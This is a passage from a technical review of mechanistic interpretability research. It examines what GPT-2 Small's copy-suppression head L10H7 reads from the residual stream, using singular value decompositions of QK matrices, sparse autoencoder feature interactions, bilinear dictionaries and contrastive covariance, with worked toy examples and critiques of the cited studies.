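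A sink can't explain how L10H7 distinguishes " John" from " Mary" in the indirect-object sentences, because a constant vector at the start marker doesn't change the difference between the two names' scores. Even given a dark key in LLaMA 2, a dark query in GPT-2 Small is only a possibility.

This result may not be typical of other large models. Cancedda tested only LLaMA 2, before any instruction tuning, and points out that other models may form sinks differently or not need them. For example, one proposed change to the softmax adds 1 to the denominator. A head's attention weights can then sum to less than one, so the head can output almost nothing by giving every token a low score.

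### Neurons that use these directions to regulate confidence

A signal in directions that the unembedding barely reads may have nothing to do with attention. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied write to such directions and regulate the model's confidence through the final normalisation. These neurons come after the last attention layer, so no head can read their output.

Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons by looking for ones with large output weights that barely favour any token over another. This combination seemed wasteful because training normally penalises large weights. The neurons' dependence on the normalisation scale is also unusual, since holding the scale fixed made no significant difference to the effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

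The same kind of neuron exists in larger GPT-2 and Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B. LLaMA 2 7B is also one of the models in which Cancedda found a dark attention sink. Stolfo and colleagues used a narrower cutoff for this model, the weakest 40 of 4,096 directions (about 1%). Weakly read directions in a single model can therefore serve at least two purposes, and finding a large dark component doesn't show which one it serves.

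In repeated text, the entropy neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue. This limits the loss when a confident guess is wrong, which is also one of the suggested reasons for copy suppression. But the neurons act on every logit, whereas L10H7 suppresses particular tokens. A head like L10H7 therefore needs information about which token the model is about to copy, while an entropy neuron needs only a signal of how confident the model should be.

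### The predicted token's direction and the main axes of variation

In the single-author preprint *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied how the whole residual stream is arranged around a prediction in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The reference at every layer is the unembedding vector of the token that the model finally predicts. Guda compared this vector with the principal axes of variation, the directions along which residual vectors differ most from one prompt to another.

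The average angle across layers and ten instruction-tuned models was 83.8 degrees for short factual and logical questions, 86.7 for story openings, and 85.8 for a mixture that included code, mathematics and several languages. At the last layer, it fell to about 73, 82 and 81 degrees, respectively. Guda interprets the near-right angles as a sign that models keep most of their variation away from the direction of the prediction, because variation along that direction could interfere with the choice of token.

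In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. The models in this comparison have between 2,880 and 8,192 dimensions, so a random direction would make an average angle of between 89 and 90 degrees with any single axis. If the angles of 84 to 87 degrees were measured against one axis at a time, the predicted token's vector would be more aligned with the main variation than expected by chance.

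If the angle is instead between the vector and a subspace spanned by k axes in d dimensions, the cosine for a random direction is roughly √(k/d). With 4,096 dimensions, 12 axes give an angle of about 87 degrees and 45 axes give 84, so the observed values could be due to chance. Neither reading supports a special separation between predictions and variation. Unembedding vectors also tend to share some directions, so the vectors of randomly chosen tokens would make a better baseline than random directions.

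The last layer is different, because it would take about 350 axes in a space of 4,096 dimensions to make an angle of 73 degrees with a random direction. At least on the short questions, the main variation between prompts seems to turn towards the predicted token by the end of the network.

This method would miss an attention sink like the one in LLaMA 2. Guda compared the residual vectors at the last token of different prompts, but the sink's vector is at the first token. That vector also never changes, so it adds nothing to the variance even though it can have a large effect on attention.

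### What happens when the directions are scrambled

Guda then divided the residual stream into four parts. The first, P, is the component along the predicted token's unembedding vector. After Guda subtracted P from every prompt's vector, D took the directions in which the remainders vary most, S took the next most variable directions, and F took the rest, at least about 99% of the dimensions. The method is meant to make D, S and F all orthogonal to P, so Guda's description of D as closest to the prediction refers only to the order of subtraction.

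To find out what the parts do, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one part at every step of text generation, about 70% of the way through the network. The rotation changes the direction of the component in that part but not its length. Guda tested ten instruction-tuned models on 80 story openings. The table gives the average position, counted from zero, of the first token that differed from the normal output. It also gives the share of classified outputs that became a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of a story. Besides D and S, Guda rotated the most variable directions within F and, as a control, a random set of 12 directions.

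| Directions rotated | Number | First changed token | Different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| S | 16 | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| Most variable part of F | 33 to 51 | 6.52 | 6.5% |
| Random directions | 12 | 22.86 | 1.5% |

Rotating D changed the first token in 64% of cases. In one Llama model, the output for a sentence about a spacecraft changed from a story to an offer to help continue the story. Rotating S usually still produced a story, but its details changed after a few words.

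The random control matches D in number of dimensions but not in how much of the residual vector it contains. Guda chose D for its high variance, so rotating it probably moves the vector much further than rotating 12 random directions does. Some of the difference between those two rows may therefore reflect how far the vector moved. A control that moved it equally far would show how much of the difference depends on which directions are rotated.

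Guda also argues that D must carry information about the next token without using the prediction's own direction, since rotating D leaves P untouched. The construction guarantees that P is untouched only if all the prompts predict the same token. Suppose the model predicts " The" after one story opening and " She" after another. The method removes the component along W_U[" The"] from the first and the component along W_U[" She"] from the second, then computes D from both. The first prompt still has its component along W_U[" She"], so D can include part of that vector, and rotating D can directly alter the second prompt's prediction. Guda leaves open whether D and S align with the unembedding vectors of competing tokens. If they do, much of what these experiments disturb is ordinary prediction.

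F isn't dark in Cancedda's sense either, because it covers nearly the whole residual stream, including many directions that strongly affect the logits of tokens other than the predicted one. In a separate experiment, Guda shuffled F's coordinates and flipped some of their signs at an early layer, which changed the next-token distribution by an average KL divergence of 2.8. Halving F's length changed it by only 0.05. This suggests that the residual vector's direction matters much more than its length, but disrupting almost the entire vector would damage any later computation, including attention.

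All of these experiments measure changes in the model's output, not attention. A rotation at 70% depth can alter the queries, keys and values of every later head, the inputs to the MLP layers, and the final logits. Guda notes that the effect of disrupting a part doesn't show what one could read from it. Guda hasn't tested whether starting from the second most likely token, or from a random direction, would produce the same ordering of D, S and F.

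## Can a head's own weights show which directions it reads?

Rotating part of the residual stream changes the input to every later layer, so it can't isolate what one head reads. The head's QK matrix narrows this down by determining which query-side directions can affect attention and which key-side directions each is paired with. A singular value decomposition of the QK matrix extracts these pairs. Cancedda applied the same method to the unembedding matrix.

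### The attention score as a sum of 64 terms

The decomposition writes a head's QK matrix as

W_QK = σ₁ ℓ₁ r₁ᵀ + σ₂ ℓ₂ r₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄ ℓ₆₄ r₆₄ᵀ

Each ℓᵢ is a unit vector on the query side, each rᵢ is a unit vector on the key side, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of the link between them. The query directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the key directions. GPT-2 Small has 64 terms per head because W_Q and W_K have 64 rows each. The attention score becomes

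s = Σ σᵢ (q · ℓᵢ)(rᵢ · k)

A term adds a lot to the score only if both projections are large and have the same sign. Here is a made-up head with five terms:

| Term | σᵢ | q · ℓᵢ | rᵢ · k | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The score is 14.2. Terms 2 and 4 together add 15.0, and the other three nearly cancel out. Term 1 has the largest singular value but slightly lowers the score, because the query and key contain little of its two directions. The weights therefore give candidate directions, but identifying which ones matter in a given text also requires the residual vectors.

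### Matching what one head writes to what another reads

The weights alone can still suggest which heads communicate. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) decomposed both QK and OV matrices into the same kind of terms. One can then compare the directions an early head writes to with those a later head reads from, without running the model. Earlier work compared whole matrices, which gives very noisy results in larger models.

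Comparing individual terms gave a clearer picture, showing that L3H0, which detects repeated tokens, connects to a group of inhibition heads mainly through two of its components. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, so this channel presumably carries the information that a name has occurred before. It feeds the inhibition heads' value inputs, which affect what those heads write rather than where they attend.

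The same comparison for L9H9 and L10H7 could show whether L9H9, the name mover, affects L10H7's query through a few directions or many, and how much those directions differ from unembedding vectors.

### Sparse attention decomposition

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, combined the weights with the residual vectors. They ran GPT-2 Small on 256 indirect-object sentences. For each pair of tokens they studied, they calculated all 64 terms and discarded as noise the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. In the example above, terms 1, 3 and 5 sum to −0.8, and adding term 4 would make the sum positive, so the rule keeps terms 2 and 4.

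It usually kept 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. The number depended on the head's function. L4H11, which attends to the previous token, used mainly one term. L8H6, an inhibition head, used roughly the same six terms across sentences. L3H0 used a broad set, which makes sense because it has to recognise a match between any two identical tokens. Attention scores also split into few terms on 256 short passages of ordinary text.

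These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rule would keep few terms even if the terms were random. If the 64 terms were independent random numbers centred on zero, the rule would keep about four of them when their total was one standard deviation above zero, and about 15 when it was three. A high score that comes from two or three terms is still striking, but one that comes from 15 or 20 might not be.

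Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, provide a better control by randomly rotating a head's singular vectors without changing its singular values. In Pythia-160M, attention in the indirect-object circuit became concentrated in fewer terms during training. By the end, only one to four directions typically accounted for a head's preference for the token it attended to. The trend disappeared with the rotated vectors, so the singular vectors seem to line up with something in the residual stream, at least for the heads in this circuit.

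### Tracing the signal to earlier heads

Franco and Crovella traced which earlier heads wrote in the few directions that account for a score. Starting from the three name movers, they projected each earlier head's output onto those directions and kept the smallest group of heads that supplied 70% of the total contribution. They then repeated the process from the heads in that group.

With all 64 directions, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to the name movers' queries, but with only the selected directions, L8H6 stood out. Earlier experiments had already identified that head as important. The trace also included connections through heads that earlier work hadn't discussed, such as L2H8, which attends to the verb. When the trace was limited to the most frequent connections, 11 of its 21 heads belonged to the previously known circuit. Some of the other ten may be real discoveries, and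 some may be errors.

Franco and Crovella tested the connections by subtracting the selected part of an earlier head's output or adding it a second time. Subtracting it made the model's answers worse for almost all the connections they tested, and adding it generally improved them. The changes to the residual vector were small, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between the vectors before and after an intervention at the later head.

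L9H6 was an exception. Removing signals from its query input reduced its attention as expected, but the model's answers improved. Measuring the change in a head's attention is therefore a safer way to find out what it reads than measuring the change in the model's answer.

### From high scores to causes of attention

Attention depends on differences between scores, so Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, decomposed the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens. They looked for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that removing what those components wrote into that subspace would have stopped the head from attending to the token.

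Some of the signals Franco and Crovella found control attention sinks. In GPT-2, they located these signals at the source token, but in Google's Gemma 2 2B they also found them at the destination token, which is the query side. Cancedda's account of the sink in LLaMA 2 left the query side open. A similar signal in L10H7's query could shift attention between the start marker and the words of the text, and the indirect-object experiments do not rule this out.

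*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refined the method as ACC++. Each candidate signal is now the output of one earlier component along one singular direction. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax, and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. For indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 Small, ACC++ reduced the average number of connections in a circuit from 639 to 154. Most of the remaining signals used only one singular direction.

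A smaller circuit can be incomplete. In the earlier example of a token that gets half its score from each component of the query, removing either half lowers its attention from 0.80 to 0.17. With a threshold of 0.2, ACC++ would stop after removing one half and leave the other out of the circuit. If the two components of L10H7's query reinforce each other in this way, ACC++ could list one and omit the other, even though both contribute equally.

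### Biases and rotary embeddings

The decomposition is simplest when one matrix determines the whole score. In GPT-2, W_Q and W_K also have bias vectors, b_Q and b_K. Franco and colleagues absorb these into the residual vectors:

s = (q + c_Q)ᵀ W_QK (k + c_K)

Here c_Q is a vector that W_Q maps to b_Q, and c_K is a vector that W_K maps to b_K. Such vectors exist as long as W_Q and W_K each have 64 independent rows, which Franco and colleagues confirmed holds comfortably in the models they studied. c_Q acts as a constant part of the query but isn't in the residual stream, so it shouldn't be counted as part of the orthogonal component.

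In models with rotary position embeddings, the QK matrix seems to change with the distance between tokens. Franco and colleagues move the rotation into the residual vectors as well. They replace q with Mq, where M depends on the token's position and satisfies

W_Q M q = R W_Q q

and R is the rotation for that position. The key side works in a similar way. Each head then has a single QK matrix and needs only one decomposition, whatever the distance.

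This makes it possible to study suppression heads in Pythia with the tools used for L10H7, as long as the query is split into its parallel and orthogonal components before M is applied. Since M is linear, the contributions of Mq∥ and Mq⊥ still add up to the full score. Comparing the rotated query with the unrotated W_U[T] would mix the effect of position with the content of the query.

### Splitting L10H7's terms

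The orthogonal component can be located more precisely by splitting each term of the score in two:

σᵢ (q∥ · ℓᵢ)(rᵢ · k) + σᵢ (q⊥ · ℓᵢ)(rᵢ · k)

In the five-term example, suppose the query has a projection of 5 on the unit vector along W_U[T], and this unit vector has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with ℓ₂ and 0.1 with ℓ₄. The parallel component then supplies 6.75 of the 9 points in term 2 but 1 of the 6 points in term 4. The head mostly reads the prediction of T through ℓ₂ and mostly reads something else through ℓ₄. The next step would be to find which earlier components write along ℓ₄ and on which texts.

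Nobody appears to have published this calculation for L10H7. Franco and Crovella's 2024 traces run backwards from the name movers, so they don't cover L10H7's query. The nearest result comes from *VISIT* (2023), a tool for visualising the flow of information through transformers. In one example, the key that a negative head attended to most is mapped back to the query side and read with the logit lens, which gives "Mary". The prediction of "Mary" is therefore prominent in the mapped vector, W_QK k, which is the query direction that raises the head's attention to that source token fastest. But a single example doesn't show how much of the vector lies in other directions.

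A fuller test would use random completions from web text, including source tokens that get little attention. For each source token T, it would calculate the 64 terms of T's score relative to the average of its competitors and split each term by W_U[T]. As with the query projection, it should repeat the split using only the part of W_U[T] that W_Q can read.

If the same few directions carried most of the orthogonal contribution for many source tokens, the signal would probably be something general, such as a sign that the next word is a name or that the head should stop attending to the sink. If the directions changed with T, the signal would be specific to the token. One could then compare its pattern across the 64 directions with the pattern that W_U[T] produces. A close match would mean that the orthogonal component repeats the prediction in a form that is different in the residual stream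 but has almost the same effect on the head.

One would also have to delete the orthogonal part of the selected terms and recompute the attention to confirm that they affect it. The test should cover more than one type of sentence, because the directions that matter for L10H7 could change with the order of the names. Franco and colleagues found a similar change in the name mover L9H9, where the signals arriving at the same destination word differ markedly depending on whether the correct name comes before or after the repeated one.

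### Fitting 50,257 tokens into 64 dimensions

Even if L10H7 read only unembedding vectors, its singular directions wouldn't closely match them. The head has only 64 directions for 50,257 tokens, so most tokens have to correspond to a pattern across many directions. If W_U[T] lay entirely in the subspace the head reads and were spread evenly across the 64 directions, its cosine similarity with each would be only 0.125. A low similarity between an active direction and W_U[T] is therefore not evidence against the simple account.

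L10H7 may also be a poor candidate for a sparse decomposition. Like L3H0, it has to match almost any token, though it matches a predicted token instead of the current one. Its scores for token identity may need a broad set of terms, as L3H0's do. If so, a few unusually large terms would be more likely to carry some additional signal.

There are too many tokens for all of them to be at right angles to each other in 64 dimensions. In any arrangement, the typical (root mean square) cosine similarity between two tokens is at least 0.125, compared with a minimum of 0.036 in the full 768 dimensions. If the arrangement were random, a token's nearest neighbour would usually have a similarity of about 0.5.

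The head can still rank the right token first, as it does for 95.72% of unembedding vectors, because a similarity of 0.5 is well below a perfect match. In a real text, it also only has to distinguish the tokens that occur there. But the query usually contains many predictions, and their overlaps add up. Suppose the model predicts " love" and a hundred other tokens, each with a component a third as large as that of " love". With random overlaps of 0.125, the other predictions would typically raise or lower the score for " love" by about 40% of what the " love" prediction itself contributes.

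This interference consists entirely of predictions, but much of it would come from the orthogonal component. The projection experiments remove it along with everything else outside W_U[T], or outside the span of T and its relatives. Some of the lost KL divergence may therefore reflect crowding in L10H7's query space rather than an additional signal. Training could reduce the interference by keeping tokens that often compete in the same text further apart. One could measure the interference directly by calculating how much the unembedding vectors of the other likely tokens contribute to each source token's score.

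### When singular directions mix signals

A head's singular vectors may not match the individual signals it reads, because singular vectors must be at right angles and the signals need not be. Suppose a head only matches " prison" with " prison" and " prisons" with " prisons", and weights both matches equally. If the two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.52 on both the query side and the key side, the head's singular directions are the sum and the difference of the tokens' vectors, with singular values of 1.52 and 0.48. The head uses the sum to detect that the word is some form of "prison" and the difference to distinguish " prison" from " prisons", so neither direction represents a single token.

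Singular vectors are also ambiguous when two singular values are equal, because the corresponding pair of directions can then be rotated without changing the matrix. When the two values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions a long way. In such cases, studying the plane that the two directions span is safer than interpreting each direction separately.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella examined when singular vectors should match features, the individual signals that add up to a residual vector. They trained a toy model in which a head had to attend whenever the query contained one feature and the key contained another. The head's strongest singular directions matched these two features. With 20 pairs of features to detect in a 50-dimensional space, all the features lined up with singular vectors. When the head had more features to detect than dimensions, some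 features overlapped, but most of the singular vectors still matched a feature. GPT-2 Small's vocabulary is nearly 800 times the number of dimensions in one of its heads, so L10H7 is a much more extreme case.

They also proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. In general, the head's best query direction for detecting a feature x is proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where Σ describes how the features are spread. When the spread is uneven, the head's reading direction may therefore tilt away from other features that would cause false detections. In toy experiments with features about as unevenly spread as GPT-2's seem to be, the average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75.

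This tilt gives another reason why L10H7 might depend on the orthogonal component. Suppose W_U[" prison"] is (1, 0) and W_U[" prisons"] is (0.52, 0.85). A head that should respond to the singular but not the plural can read the direction (1, −0.61). If the model predicts only the plural, the parallel component adds 0.52 to the score for " prison" and the orthogonal component subtracts 0.52. Deleting the orthogonal component would make the head attend to " prison" by mistake. In this example, the orthogonal component only corrects for the overlap between the two predictions. The pair is just an illustration, since L10H7 seems to treat singular and plural as related, but the same could happen with unrelated tokens whose unembedding directions overlap.

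### From a direction to a meaning

Finding an active direction doesn't reveal what it represents. Franco and Crovella showed that the key directions L9H9 uses most often separate names from other words, which makes sense for a name mover. But they tested this only on words from their indirect-object sentences, and the same directions might respond to something broader in other text.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues automated this step. For each signal, they found the pairs of tokens in a large text collection that activated it most, and had a language model write a short description. A language model then judged whether the description fitted these pairs better than random ones. The descriptions reliably did so for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. A description only has to do better than chance, so it can pass while being vague or partly wrong. Franco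 and colleagues call their interpretations suggestive but not conclusive. The method also doesn't trace what causes an MLP layer to write a signal, so the origin of some signals remains unknown.

Another approach starts from a feature and looks for its directions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates a chosen feature by comparing how queries and keys vary together when the feature matches and when it does not. This gives the number of dimensions the feature occupies and its directions in the queries and in the keys. The method recovered interpretable subspaces in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B for features such as the semantic category of a word.

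For L10H7, a researcher could compare source tokens that the model is predicting with the same tokens in texts where it isn't predicting them. If the resulting query directions lay partly outside the span of the unembedding vectors of T and related tokens, that would be direct evidence that the model has a second way to represent the prediction. But this method can only test features that the researcher chooses in advance.

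## Can learned features say what the component encodes?

McDougall and colleagues defined L10H7's orthogonal component by subtraction, so we know what it leaves out but not what it contains. A sparse autoencoder can break such a vector into parts without anyone having to guess the parts in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a dictionary of directions, called features. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions, but training pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. For a residual vector x, this gives

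x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + e

Here dᵢ is the direction of a feature, zᵢ is its strength in this vector (zero for most features), b is a constant bias, and e is the reconstruction error, which is what the autoencoder fails to rebuild. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts where it is strongest. Feature directions don't have to be at right angles to each other, unlike the singular vectors of a QK matrix, so " prison" and " prisons" can each have their own feature.

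Learned features sometimes reveal things nobody was looking for. Sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small's attention layers suggested that the model finds the indirect object by tracking whether a name comes before or after " and". Researchers had thought that it tracked the positions of the two names.

We can split each feature's direction along W_U[T] just as we split the query. Suppose a feature is active whenever the model is about to predict " love", and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with W_U[" love"]. Most of the feature then lies in the orthogonal component, even though the feature represents only that prediction. This would fit the idea that the orthogonal component is a by-product of how name movers write. A feature for something like "this phrase has occurred before" would be a different kind of signal.

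### From features to attention scores

Because the attention score is linear in the query and in the key, it becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each side. If zᵢ is the strength of a feature at the destination and yⱼ the strength of a feature at the source, the pair contributes

zᵢ yⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ)

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add terms for the bias and the reconstruction errors, so that all the terms sum to the head's actual score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives similar equations for the query and key but leaves out the reconstruction error and normalisation. Its equations therefore describe how the head would process the reconstructed vectors, which may differ from how it processes the real ones.

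Here is a made-up table for L10H7 at " and" in "All's fair in love and", with the earlier " love" as the source. Two features are active on each side, with their strengths in brackets. The example has no bias, and the autoencoder rebuilds the key perfectly.

| Query side | "This token is love" (4) | "This token is a noun" (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Say love" (3) | 6.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| "End of a stock phrase" (2) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
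| Reconstruction error | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 9.2 | 1.8 | 11.0 |

The largest entry, 6.0, is the product of the two strengths, 3 and 4, and a value of 0.5 from the head's weights. Kamath and colleagues use labels like "say love" for features that promote a particular next token, rather than features for a token already in the text.

To find the orthogonal component's share, we also have to split the rows. Suppose 3.0 of the 6.6 points from the "say love" feature come from its part along W_U[" love"], and the other two rows are entirely orthogonal. The orthogonal component then supplies 8.0 points: 3.6 from the rest of the "say love" feature, 1.8 from the stock-phrase feature and 2.6 from the error. The error is about a quarter of the whole score but about a third of the orthogonal component's share, which is the part we wanted to explain.

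An autoencoder can leave a gap like this even if it reconstructs the residual stream well. If it explains 90% of the variance, the error is typically about 32% as long as the activation's deviation from its mean, because variance depends on squared length. L10H7 reads only 64 of the 768 dimensions, and ordinary training doesn't specifically reduce the error in those 64. Most of the error might lie outside them, or it might contain much of the signal we are looking for.

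The table also explains only one source token's score, while attention depends on how the scores of different source tokens compare. Kamath and colleagues can calculate a table for every source token, but they have no automatic way to pick out the entries that stop a head from attending elsewhere. Subtracting one table from the other is enough to compare two given tokens, such as the names in an indirect-object sentence.

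*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) applies the same approach to what a head writes, breaking down its outputs as well as its inputs into features. For L10H7, this could show whether the head suppresses " prison" and " prisons" through a single feature. If it does, that would support the idea of semantic copy suppression.

### A name mover in the same layer

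The closest published example is for L10H0, the name mover in the same layer as L10H7. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) breaks down L10H0's scores for the two names in indirect-object sentences. Its dictionaries are supervised, so the researchers chose what the features should represent: the indirect object, the subject, and the position of the names.

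Almost every pair of features contributed close to nothing, except for pairs in which the query and key features matched. The indirect-object features matched at the indirect object, the subject features at the first mention of the subject, and the position features mattered at both. Dictionaries built in other ways gave tables that were less sparse and harder to interpret.

The researchers then looked for the earlier heads that supply these features to L10H0's query. The indirect-object features in the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 had a significant direct effect, but those in the outputs of the inhibition heads did not. L10H0 therefore seems to read the name that the layer 9 name movers have already found.

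L10H7 receives the same outputs from L9H6 and L9H9, but it may read different parts of them. One could test this by splitting each name's feature vector into a part along that name's unembedding vector and a remainder, then calculating how much each part adds to L10H7's score. The position matches in L10H0 also show that a query in this layer can combine a name with its position, even if the name movers don't supply both.

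A supervised dictionary can't reveal a signal that its labels leave out. It also defines each feature using one kind of sentence, so the indirect-object feature might represent any name the model is about to predict, or something specific to sentences about giving.

### Learning features from attention patterns

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct everything in the residual stream, including information that no head in the next layer uses. Many differences in attention scores also have little effect, because the softmax turns all very low scores into almost no attention. Bilinear dictionary learning, a method from 2024, avoids both problems by training features to reproduce attention patterns instead of activations.

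The method has two steps:

1. It trains one dictionary for queries and another for keys, each with 2,400 features. Both take the normalised residual stream as input and together produce queries and keys for all the heads in a layer. The main part of the training compares the resulting attention patterns with the real ones. Additional losses keep the queries and keys close to the originals, since rotating both in the same way would leave every score unchanged.
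2. It lists how strongly each query feature interacts with each key feature in each of the layer's 12 heads, which gives about 69 million entries. It then trains a mask to delete as many entries as possible while preserving the attention patterns.

In layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, each dictionary used an average of 14 to 20 features at a time. The mask kept 25,000 to 51,000 entries, less than 0.1% of the total. The interactions are less sparse than this suggests, because 80 to 95% of the features were never active and the mask could delete their entries without any effect. Among the features that did activate, the mask removed about 80 to 90% of the pairs.

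Putting the learned attention patterns into the model preserved almost all of its performance, compared with ablating the patterns. But ablating them did relatively little damage, so this is a fairly easy test. The test also covers a whole layer at once, so the dictionary could reproduce most heads well and L10H7 badly without much effect on the result.

With this method, the same pair of features was the most active for both L10H7 and L10H0 in indirect-object sentences. The key feature responds to names, especially to the last token of a multi-token name. The query feature seems to respond to prepositions and conjunctions, which often come before a name. Another query feature that pairs strongly with the name feature is active on titles that a name should follow.

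L10H7 may therefore read a general signal that the next word could be a name, which was one possible explanation for the improved query projection's failures on capitalised words.

However, this feature pair should raise the scores for " John" and " Mary" by similar amounts, so L10H7 must get the name's identity from other features or a combination of several.

The dictionaries' small size may also favour general features. Because 80 to 95% of the 2,400 features are unused, each dictionary has only about 120 to 480 for all 12 heads. L10H7 can match almost any of 50,257 tokens, so most tokens can't have their own feature. We'd expect a small dictionary to learn a feature for names in general, even if the head mostly reads predictions of particular names.

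It's also unclear whether the query feature lies outside the unembedding directions. It could largely be the average unembedding vector of common names, in which case it would be a prediction that a name comes next. A simple first check would be to compare the names' unembedding vectors with the residual stream direction that determines when the feature becomes active. Nobody appears to have published that comparison or removed the feature from L10H7's query to see how the head's attention changes. The feature labels are also uncertain, because the texts that activate a feature most strongly may not be typical of its use.

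The dictionaries also contained some query features active on a large share of tokens. One of them paired strongly with a key feature active only on the start marker, and this pair affected several heads. So in GPT-2 Small, a signal in the residual stream seems to direct attention to the sink, in addition to any constant preference in the heads' weights. If L10H7 reads this signal, the query projections would have removed it.

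### Steering features in a large model

Kamath and colleagues applied feature pairs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model much larger than GPT-2 Small. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer rather than on the outputs of individual layers, because training on layer outputs let errors build up from layer to layer until they dominated the results.

One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt". The heads that copy "Sally" attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the "Sally" token, but only where it affected the selected heads' attention scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

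They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of the rest, fewer than half as many heads were enough, so they suspect that later heads attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. This is another reason to test a feature in L10H7 by measuring the head's attention rather than the model's answer.

Other tests changed the query. When Haiku had to give the opposite of the French word "petit" (small), weakening the "opposite" features in the query made it predict "petit" or a synonym. Another prompt asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour in the question is correct, and another when it is wrong. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature in these heads' queries and added a "red" one. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the model's answer changed from yes to no.

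These experiments are better evidence about what a head reads than a list of strong feature pairs, because they change a particular feature and leave the rest of the query unchanged. One could run the same test on L10H7 by adding only the orthogonal part of a "say love" feature to its query, much as McDougall and colleagues did with the output of L9H9.

A large part of some scores came from the bias. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the constant part of the query gave the relevant heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers. This tendency became stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Some copying heads had a similar tendency to attend to names. L10H7's orthogonal component may contain a similar constant part.

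The reconstruction error contributes its own terms to each score, so the unexplained share can differ from prompt to prompt. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could trace the attention to features marking "1945" as correct, but they couldn't find out how the model recognises the correct answer because the information from other tokens that produced those features was hidden in the error.

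### Contrastive covariance

Contrastive covariance tests a chosen feature without a dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, work with the short vectors that a head computes from its inputs, which we can write as q̂ = W_Q q and k̂ = W_K k. For each query, they choose one key that matches it on the feature of interest and one that doesn't, and keep everything else the same as far as possible. They then calculate

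ΔC = E[q̂ k̂₊ᵀ] − E[q̂ k̂₋ᵀ]

where k̂₊ is the matching key, k̂₋ is the other key, and E is an average over many examples. Each product is a matrix that records how every coordinate of the query varies with every coordinate of the key. Anything unrelated to the chosen feature should contribute the same amount to both averages and cancel.

Suppose a head has only two dimensions. The first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The product of the query's and key's first coordinates is 1 when their colours match and −1 when they differ. The products involving shape average to zero when the key's shape is chosen at random. ΔC therefore has one nonzero entry, a 2 in the top left corner, which correctly shows that colour takes up one dimension.

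In general, a singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the feature's directions in the query and in the key. The number of directions needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm is an estimate of the feature's dimension.

Lee and colleagues first tested this on single attention heads with 8 or 16 dimensions. The heads had to find one of 16 vectors by matching two hidden variables, whose dimensions the researchers had set. The method recovered each variable's dimension as long as the two variables fit into the head together. The researchers also swapped parts of the keys between the correct vector and another one. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention to the other vector, while swapping random parts of the same size had a much smaller effect.

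They then studied two kinds of head in Llama 3.1 8B. Filter heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. Binding heads help answer questions like "Which box is the jam in?" after a list of objects and boxes, and can find the right box from the object's identity or from its place in the list.

| Feature | Dimensions | Effect of exchanging it between two keys |
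|---|---|---|
| Category | 1 for each category | Moves part of the attention |
| Place in the list | Usually 2 or 3 | Moves some of the attention |
| Identity of the object | Usually 9 or 10 | Moves some of the attention |
| Place and identity together | | Moves most of the attention |

Random directions had much less effect in both tasks. Lee and colleagues repeated the interventions on both kinds of head in Qwen 3 4B. Because some attention to the original category remained in Llama, they think its filter heads also read features that the method didn't capture.

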